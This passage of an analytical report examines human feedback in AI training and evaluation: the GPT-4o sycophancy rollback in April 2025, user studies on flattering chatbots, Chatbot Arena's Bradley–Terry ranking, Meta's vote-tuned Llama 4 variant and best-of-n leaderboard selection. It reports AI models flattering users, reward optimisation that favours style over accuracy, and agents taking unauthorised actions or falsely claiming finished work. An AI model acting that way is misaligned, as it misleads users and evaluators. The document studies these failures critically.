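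Sufficiency fell on 17 of the 40 tasks. On a matrix task, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate results. In 2024, the solutions had instead become long and confused. Rewarding only the answer does nothing to prevent either outcome. When Yu and colleagues added rewards for sufficiency and for reasoning that affects the answer, both measures improved and accuracy stayed the same. This is further evidence that the legibility tax is avoidable, but a model judged the reasoning, and people may not find the improved reasoning easier to follow.

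More accurate models sometimes write reasoning that is less useful to weaker models, but not always. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weaker models partial reasoning from 12 stronger ones and measured how often it led them to the right answer. Accuracy and usefulness had a weak negative correlation (−0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 but ranked eleventh for usefulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for usefulness. Reasoning that helps a weaker model isn't necessarily easy to read, since some of the most useful reasoning was long and repetitive.

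People seem to find long reasoning tiring. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) had 100 people rate four kinds of reasoning for question answering, with 25 people per kind. On a five-point scale for whether they could follow each step without confusion, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had a median rating of 3.46, compared with 4.54 for short summaries of it. Yet R1's full reasoning was the best training material for three of the four models the researchers trained.

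Many developers now show users a summary of the model's reasoning and keep the full version separate. Raters who compare such systems judge the summary and the final answer, so they may prefer a policy whose reasoning they could not have followed. The mathematics contractors had no summary to read, because the policy's working was also its explanation.

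## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: user tests against expert testers

The mathematics contractors judged solutions that researchers had chosen, using a standard the researchers had written. A company with a popular chatbot can instead give a new version to some of its users and see whether they like it. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The users in the test seemed to like the update, but some of OpenAI's own expert testers felt something was slightly off. OpenAI released the update, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy.

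OpenAI published two accounts of the episode. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* is a short notice from the week of the withdrawal. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), posted on 2 May, describes how the company trains and reviews its updates. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) called the April notice "relatively thin" and welcomed the detail in the May account. Neither account gives test results, so outsiders can't tell how much the test users liked the update or how many there were.

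### A reward based on users' clicks

OpenAI trains ChatGPT updates by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, each with its own weight. These signals measure, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It also included changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data.

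OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, which probably made the shift larger. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own. An example with invented numbers shows how such changes can still do harm together. Suppose a candid answer beats a flattering one by 0.2 on the primary signal but loses by 0.3 on each of two new signals. If the new signals have a combined weight of w and the primary signal has the rest, then

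lead of the candid answer = 0.2 × (1 − w) − 0.3 × w.

If one new signal is added at a weight of 0.25, the candid answer still leads by 0.075. Adding both raises w to 0.5 and puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.05, so a developer who tested each signal separately would have missed the problem.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and neither account reports a training run without the thumbs signal, which would have tested the explanation. The accounts also differ slightly. In April, OpenAI described thumbs feedback as a normal part of its training and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In May, it described the thumbs reward as an addition. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used thumbs feedback in some other way, but it doesn't explain the difference.

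Commentators suggested other causes. MacStories pointed to a change in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, as possibly responsible. OpenAI mentions the system prompt only as part of the remedy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* blames lapses in quality control during training, which is a fair criticism but doesn't identify which change caused the problem. *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* argues that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some users' delusions for a while, and that the update made this much worse. If so, the new reward could explain why things got worse, but not the whole problem.

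### What the reviewers noticed

Before a release, OpenAI runs the new model on fixed sets of test questions, which it calls offline evaluations. They cover mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and the April update generally did well on them. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but had not yet made that research part of the release process.

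Expert testers also talk to each new model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". They are experienced staff who know the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

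The experts had therefore given a vague warning without identifying the problem. OpenAI had to decide whether that was enough to hold back the update when the offline evaluations and the users' responses were both positive. It released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the model's flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

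User feedback had supported the release and then helped to reverse it, but OpenAI does not say which feedback led to the reversal. Perhaps people rate single replies but complain about patterns. Someone might approve of each compliment and still object, after twenty, that the model praises everything.

### How a live test differs from a blind review

In a live A/B test, a company gives different versions of a product to different groups of users and compares the groups. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, usage patterns and users' choices between two answers shown side by side. These side-by-side choices resemble the reviews that researchers run, except that users are choosing between answers to their own questions.

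| | Blind side-by-side review | Live A/B test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The same for both policies | Whatever each user asks |
| What a person sees | Both outputs | Mostly one version |
| Standard | Usually written instructions | The user's own |
| Who gives a verdict | Every rater, on every assigned pair | Users who choose to click |
| What the developer counts | Preferences between outputs | Average satisfaction and usage |

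Users have some advantages as judges. They know what they wanted, can continue a conversation as long as they like, and may find out later whether the advice worked. ChatGPT also had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a test on one in a thousand would have included 500,000 people. Detecting a rise in the thumbs-up rate from 80% to 81%, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, takes about 25,000 rated replies per version, which is more than a panel of experts could realistically read.

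The extra precision applies only to average user satisfaction, which is what the test measures. Suppose that in 20% of conversations the user is mistaken and a good answer would tell them so. In the other 80%, a candid and a flattering version of a model do equally well, and each earns a thumbs-up 85% of the time. When the user is mistaken, the candid version earns a thumbs-up 60% of the time and the flattering version 90%. Overall approval is then 80% for the candid version and 86% for the flattering one. The entire gain comes from conversations in which the flattering version gave the worse answer, and a larger sample would only make the developer more certain of the 86%.

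A user who asks whether their business plan is any good also has a personal interest in the answer, unlike a rater paid to compare two replies to a stranger. Raters can follow written instructions to mark down unearned praise, but users who receive such praise have no instructions for judging it.

Another weakness of the April test was that OpenAI evaluated the update by counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback it had used as part of the training. Any tendency of users to click thumbs-up when the model agreed with them would have affected both the training and the test.

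### Do people rate flattering answers higher?

OpenAI's explanation depends on users preferring agreement. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being a person in a Reddit dispute whom readers there had judged to be in the wrong. Each participant read one reply that either approved or disapproved of the person's actions. On a seven-point quality scale, participants rated the approving replies 0.64 points higher in one experiment and 0.90 points higher in the other.

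In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model for eight turns. They rated the sycophantic model 0.46 points higher for quality (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.66) and 0.61 points higher for willingness to use it again. The interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so if ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen quality rating of the sycophantic model would be higher than one of the other model about 59% of the time. The effect was no larger than in the imagined disputes, even though people had a personal stake, but the experiments differed in other ways too.

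Participants who had received sycophantic replies were also more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. When they wrote to the other person, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. The main limitation is that the rival model gave only disapproving replies. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because people often read neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore show that people prefer approval to criticism, but not that they want more approval than an ordinary chatbot gives.

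*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes a neutral option, and its design is closer to side-by-side review. In one of its studies, 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic system was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The reported test statistic implies that about 25% and 20% chose the other two. If people chose between any two systems in the same proportions, they would pick the sycophantic one over either of the others about 70% of the time. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

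Two other studies compared sycophantic chatbots with an ordinary one. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The ordinary version had no special instructions, another put accuracy before agreement, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. On five-point scales, people rated the accuracy-first version 0.78 points lower than the ordinary one for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. The sycophantic versions scored no better than the ordinary one.

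In a separate automated test, a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers. The accuracy-first version finished with 82% of its answers correct, the ordinary version with 60% and the most sycophantic with 9%. Users' ratings would not have revealed the gap between the ordinary and most sycophantic versions. Naveed and Fain note that they measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, and that their instructions may have changed the model's warmth as well as how often it agreed.

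Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that extra flattery can lower ratings. Their 1,510 participants each made ten decisions, such as how to invest money or update a forecast. They discussed some of these with an ordinary chatbot, some with a more sycophantic one and some with none. Of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised, 62% supported the participant's existing leaning, compared with 77% for the sycophantic one. Participants found the sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable (p < 0.01 for both). They were also slightly less willing to use it again, though the evidence for this is weaker (p < 0.10). Many of the tasks paid more for better decisions, which gave participants a reason to want information as well as support.

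| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, imagined disputes | Approving against disapproving | Quality +0.64 and +0.90 out of 7 |
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Approving against disapproving | Quality +0.46 out of 7 |
| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | Sycophantic, neutral or challenging | 54.6% chose sycophantic |
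| Naveed and Fain | Ordinary against accuracy-first | Satisfaction +0.64 out of 5 |
| Naveed and Fain | Sycophantic against ordinary | No significant difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | More sycophantic against ordinary | Less useful and less enjoyable |

The results are mostly consistent if people dislike being contradicted but already get about as much agreement as they want from ordinary chatbots. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest a similar explanation. The choice among three systems fits less well, since more people chose the sycophantic system than the neutral one. However, the neutral system may have been less agreeable than an ordinary chatbot.

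On this account, users in OpenAI's test should not have liked an update more sycophantic than the version they already had. They may have liked something else about it. The kind of flattery may also matter. The researchers got flattery by telling a model to be agreeable, whereas a reward based on clicks would favor whatever kind of agreement users click on. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people who found a chatbot obsequious tended to rate its information lower, while those who found it excited tended to rate it higher. Training on clicks could therefore make a model enthusiastic without making it fawn obviously.

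The live-chat experiments used short conversations. Conlon and Schwardmann's lasted at most four minutes, and Naveed and Fain's averaged between three and four exchanges. These were too short to test OpenAI's claim that it had failed to account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

### Faults that users catch and model judges miss

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) offers evidence against ignoring users and letting a language model judge instead. The study used 1,000 real examples of what people write when a chatbot gets something wrong, such as a follow-up message pointing out a mistake. Models revised each faulty reply once with the user's message and once without it. A larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the message and 70% without it. A smaller model fixed 53% with the message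 and 26% without it.

A stronger model then compared the two revisions side by side. When only the revision that used the feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred it in just 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. Some of the remaining cases were ties, which counted as errors, rather than choices of the faulty revision. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found signs that the judge favoured changes in style over corrections of substance.

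The figures from real conversations are uncertain because a model also decided which revisions had fixed the problem. When human annotators checked a sample of those decisions, the kappa was only 0.24. A second experiment is more reliable on this point, with a kappa of 0.81. The researchers inserted errors into good replies to difficult prompts and used simulated feedback. The judge preferred the corrected revision in 55% of cases when the larger model wrote the revisions and 81% when the smaller one did. It failed less often than on the real conversations, but still often with the larger model.

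The study has no side-by-side human comparison of the revisions because annotators found the task too difficult. The replies were long and covered many specialised subjects. The study shows that users' messages contain information that a model judge can miss, but it does not show that a human panel would have judged better.

It also gives only limited support to a reward based on thumbs, because most of the benefit came from users' explanations. On a sample of the replies with inserted errors, the smaller model fixed 49% without feedback, 60% when told only that something was wrong, and 81% when told what to change. A thumbs-down conveys roughly what the model was told in the second case. For the larger model, being told only that something was wrong raised the share fixed from 86% to 90%.

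Users' complaints also differ in how widely they apply. A filtering model judged that only 48% of the real complaints would be relevant to everyone who asked the same question. Others were matters of taste, such as when a user asked for a recipe and only afterwards requested a vegan version.

Users can easily tell when a command fails or an answer addresses the wrong question, but they have trouble noticing when praise for their own idea is undeserved. OpenAI writes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up may be weaker evidence that something went right, so a developer could weight the two differently.

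### What OpenAI said it would change

OpenAI announced that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It would also treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds for stopping a release, based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good. It would give more weight to experts' spot checks and send some updates first to users who volunteered to test them and comment. In its April notice, OpenAI had also promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight when it collects and uses feedback.

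The commitment to let testers' impressions stop a release addresses the April decision most directly. OpenAI doesn't specify how strong those impressions must be, and a simple majority of testers would be a poor rule. Suppose each of ten testers has a 20% chance of noticing a subtle fault. There is an 89% chance that at least one will notice it (1 − 0.8¹⁰), but on average only two will, and a vote would overrule them. Stopping every release that worries a single tester would be too strict. If each tester has a 5% chance of feeling uneasy about a harmless update, at least one will object to 40% of harmless updates. A vague objection is more useful as a reason to run a specific test before deciding.

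Letting more people try an update before release would not help much if they were asked only whether they liked it, but asking them directly about flattery might. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, people rated chatbots designed to be highly sycophantic 2.32 standard deviations higher for sycophancy than chatbots designed to be less sycophantic, a very large difference. The question would need careful wording, because participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described a sycophantic model as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

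## Public votes as a training target: Chatbot Arena and Llama 4

Chatbot Arena is a public website that collects blind comparisons from anyone who visits, whereas most users in OpenAI's April test saw a single version of a product they already used. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor can continue the conversation before voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists the four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

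The site began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena, then Arena in early 2026. By June 2026, visitors had cast more than 82 million votes, according to Arena (2026).

Most matchups on Chatbot Arena can't show which of two reward signals was better, because models from different companies also differ in size, data and much else. But developers also enter several unreleased variants of one model under code names to see which scores best. If the variants differ only in their reward signal, the public is comparing those signals side by side. A high rank is good publicity, so developers have a reason to train for the voters' approval.

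### From votes to a score

Arena ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every model a positive strength π such that

probability that A beats B = π_A / (π_A + π_B).

A computer finds the model strengths that best fit all the recorded votes. This method accounts for the strength of each model's opponents and can rank two models that were never compared directly if they share opponents.

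The leaderboard shows the strengths on a scale like that of chess ratings, where a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The expected win rate of the higher-rated model is therefore

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)).

With a gap of 100 points, the higher-rated model's win rate is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64%. A gap of 20 points gives 53%. The scores are only relative, so a model can lead the table even if voters often click "both are bad".

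The formula also assumes that one number describes a model's strength on every kind of prompt. Singh, Nan and colleagues (*The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025) simulated four models whose strengths depended on the task. One of them beat another 90% of the time on one task and 20% on the other. When the mix of tasks changed and the researchers withdrew one model halfway through, the final ranking of all four changed. Something similar could happen on Chatbot Arena. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025, and the researchers counted 205 of 243 public models that the site had quietly stopped showing.

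### The experimental Maverick

Meta released its Llama 4 models, including Maverick, in April 2025. In its announcement, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced, Meta wrote that "an experimental chat version" of Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena. That score put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

The downloadable version was different, and users soon noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the leaderboard entry. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, with the prompts, answers and votes. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted. LMArena also entered the downloadable version, which ranked below several older models,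 including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to AI News.

In a statement that Willison (2025) quoted on 8 April, LMArena criticised Meta for not making it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena said it would update its policies. Meta told reporters that it experiments with many variants and that this entry was "a chat optimized version" that also did well on the site. Meta had a partial defence, since the entry's name included "Experimental" and the rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions, as Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. But Meta did not warn readers that the score didn't apply to the model they could download.

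Meta hasn't explained how it trained the two versions differently, so the case can't be treated as a clean comparison of two reward signals. The votes also don't show which version was more accurate, but they do show that a developer can move up many places on the leaderboard by adapting a model to the voters. A developer choosing by votes alone would have released the experimental version, but Meta released the other one.

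### Twenty-seven private variants

Later that month, Singh and colleagues reported that a sample of contests from January to March 2025 included 27 unreleased models from Meta, all tested in the run-up to Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had 43 when they also counted the separate leaderboard for questions about images. They found none from academic laboratories. A company could see its unreleased models' scores privately and publish only the best. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, which they disclose in the paper.

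Singh and colleagues tested how much repeated entries help by entering two identical copies of a small Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The 38-point gap between the variants corresponds to a 55% win rate for the higher-scoring one.

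LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. LMArena says its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any company may test as many variants as the site has capacity for. It had helped Cohere test nine since January. It also notes that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap, so their scores are consistent with equal quality. That is correct, but the researchers were arguing that a company can benefit from this kind of noise.

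The main disagreement was about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues estimated it by simulation, and their paper reports about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena replied that the simulated gain depends entirely on how much variation the researchers assumed. Its own estimate was about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrive.

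### Why the best of many looks better than it is

A rough calculation can check these figures. Suppose a company enters N equally good variants, each with a random error in its score, and publishes the highest score. That score will usually be too high, because the top variant is the one with the most favorable error.

A win rate near 50% from n votes has a standard error of 0.5/√n. At that level, each percentage point of win rate corresponds to about 7 points on the leaderboard, so the standard error of a score is about 347/√n. For 1,000 votes, the minimum that Arena requires, the standard error is 11 points and the 95% interval is about ±21 points, close to the intervals for the two identical copies.

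If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true score, and the highest of 27 is 2.00 above it.

| Equally good variants | Expected excess, 1,000 votes each | Expected excess, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

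The last figure is close to LMArena's 11, so LMArena seems right that luck alone adds little. An excess of 22 points corresponds to a win rate of 53%, but it can lift a model several places where scores are close. Votes cast after the choice do not have this error. If the published score mixes them with an equal number of votes from the test, half of the excess remains.

Real variants differ in quality, however. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and voting adds an error with a standard deviation of 11. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 11²), or about 23 points, and the best of 27 variants will score about 46 points above the average. About 35 of those points are a real advantage with voters and 11 are luck, so the lead would shrink to about 35 points in a new round of voting.

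LMArena regards the lasting part of the gain as a benefit. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, it said that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". This is true to the extent that voters prefer better answers. If some variants score well because they write longer or more cheerful answers, the company will select for length or cheerfulness, and new voters with the same tastes will also favour the chosen variant. Picking the best of 27 variants is a mild form of the best-of-n selection that researchers use to study over-optimisation, with votes as the reward.

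### Arena's rules in 2026

Arena still lets developers test several variants before a release and gives them the scores privately. Its current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, limit the public leaderboard to models that are generally available. The one exception is a model that the public can already use on Arena and that its developer promises to release within two weeks. The developer must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the entry until it can test the released model. The September 2025 rules (LMArena, 2025) had no such clause, but Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated 30 April, includes it.

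These rules would keep out an entry like the experimental Maverick, unless Meta released that version to everyone. They do less to stop a developer from testing many variants and publishing only the best one's score. If a developer tested a model anonymously before release, Arena marks its score as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues had asked that developers disclose how many variants they tried and how the rest scored, but the rules don't require this.

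Arena also shares conversations from these tests with the developers, who can use them to improve their models. According to its *FAQ*, Arena earns its income by selling evaluations to companies, including AI developers. Some of the companies it ranks are therefore also its customers, though this doesn't show that its scores are biased.

### Subtracting style from the score

A voter may prefer an answer for its layout and length rather than its content. In August 2024, the site's operators tried to separate the two, in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). They added measures of style to the Bradley–Terry formula. With length alone, the formula becomes

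probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B + γz))),

where β is the logarithm of a model's strength, z measures how much longer A's answer is than B's, and γ is the effect of length on votes. The regression estimates every β and γ together from the same votes. A model that wins mainly when its answers are longer gets a lower β than its raw win rate would suggest.

LMSYS calculates z by dividing the difference in length by the combined length of both answers, then normalising the result. Twenty extra tokens therefore matter much more when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens than when they have 500 and 520. LMSYS treats headings, lists and bold text similarly.

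Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If z is in standard deviations, an answer one standard deviation longer wins 56% of the time against an equally strong model. That equals 43 points on the leaderboard, about twice what the best of 27 equal variants would gain by luck.

| Model | Overall rank | With style control | Rank on hard prompts | With style control |
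|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |

Three of these models tied for sixth place before the correction, but afterward they ranged from fourth to eighteenth. A shift that large could reverse a developer's choice between two rewards.

In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emoji and tone to the regression, using a language model to classify tone. With these additions, Grok-3 and the experimental Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time before any correction for length or layout. Emoji had almost no effect of their own (−0.004), while length again had the largest effect (0.238). Maverick may therefore have won few votes with the emoji that readers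 noticed and many more with the length of its answers.

The correction can also go too far. Some answers are longer because they explain the reasoning, and voters may prefer them for that. The regression doesn't separate explanation from padding, so it may lower a model's score for being thorough. LMSYS acknowledged the problem and said it hoped to run randomised trials. Varying an answer's length while keeping its content fixed would give a much better estimate of how length alone affects votes.

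The right correction also depends on the setting. In August 2025, the operators found that style affected votes differently on their search leaderboard, so they returned to the plain formula there while they studied why. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records two more biases, found in May 2026 in votes from ordinary chats that Arena had turned into blind contests. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and favoured models from the same company as the model they had just been using. Arena added a term to the formula for each bias.

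### Confident errors

Style control can only correct for style features that someone has measured. Suppose two answers have the same length, layout and cheerfulness, but one is wrong and sounds more certain. If voters prefer it for its certainty, the regression includes no style difference that explains their votes, so the model's estimated strength rises. Adding a measure of certainty would help a little, but it would also penalise models whose answers sound certain because they are right. Distinguishing justified from unjustified certainty requires gold labels, which most prompts on a public website don't have.

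In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small open models to imitate ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated the models' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's, but targeted tests showed little or no gain on tasks that the imitation data didn't cover, and no improvement in factual knowledge. The models had learned ChatGPT's style, which was mostly what the crowd workers had judged.

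In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had models answer more or less assertively and asked crowd workers to mark the errors. The workers missed more factual errors when the answer was assertive. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave raters answers with deliberate flaws. The raters were harder on answers that were too short or ungrammatical than on answers with factual errors.

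The models in these experiments are now very old, but some evidence from 2025 supports the same conclusion. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a seven-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of data. The copy trained without Chatbot Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against a rival model on prompts from the site, while the copy trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%. Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, were 66.5% and 65.9% respectively. As with the imitation models, the answers became much more appealing while measured knowledge stayed about the same.

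LMArena objects that a language model, not human voters, judged these comparisons. The objection is serious because the 2025 conference paper *Style Outweighs Substance* found that model judges' preferences did not track more concrete measures of quality. The experiment is therefore better evidence about model judges' preferences than about the public's.

Real votes support this more directly. *Search Arena* voters who rewarded irrelevant citations trusted a sign of reliability without checking the claim, as did the crowd workers who missed errors in assertive answers. The *SciArena* votes weaken the case, because people judging scientific questions were more discerning about citations and less swayed by length. Raters who know the subject, or have a reason to check, may be harder to fool than the crowd workers of 2023. None of this later work repeats the test of assertive tone, so it can't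 show whether that effect has shrunk.

Arena has begun to use evidence besides votes. Its leaderboard for agents, which opened in June 2026, also counts what happens during a task, such as whether the user downloads the file or has to correct the agent. In October 2026, Arena added an index of unauthorised actions, false attribution and claims to have finished work that the agent had not done. A user who sees only a confident final message could easily miss all three. Arena relies on a language model to detect at least some of the failures it counts on the agent leaderboard, so those scores depend on how well that model recognises them.
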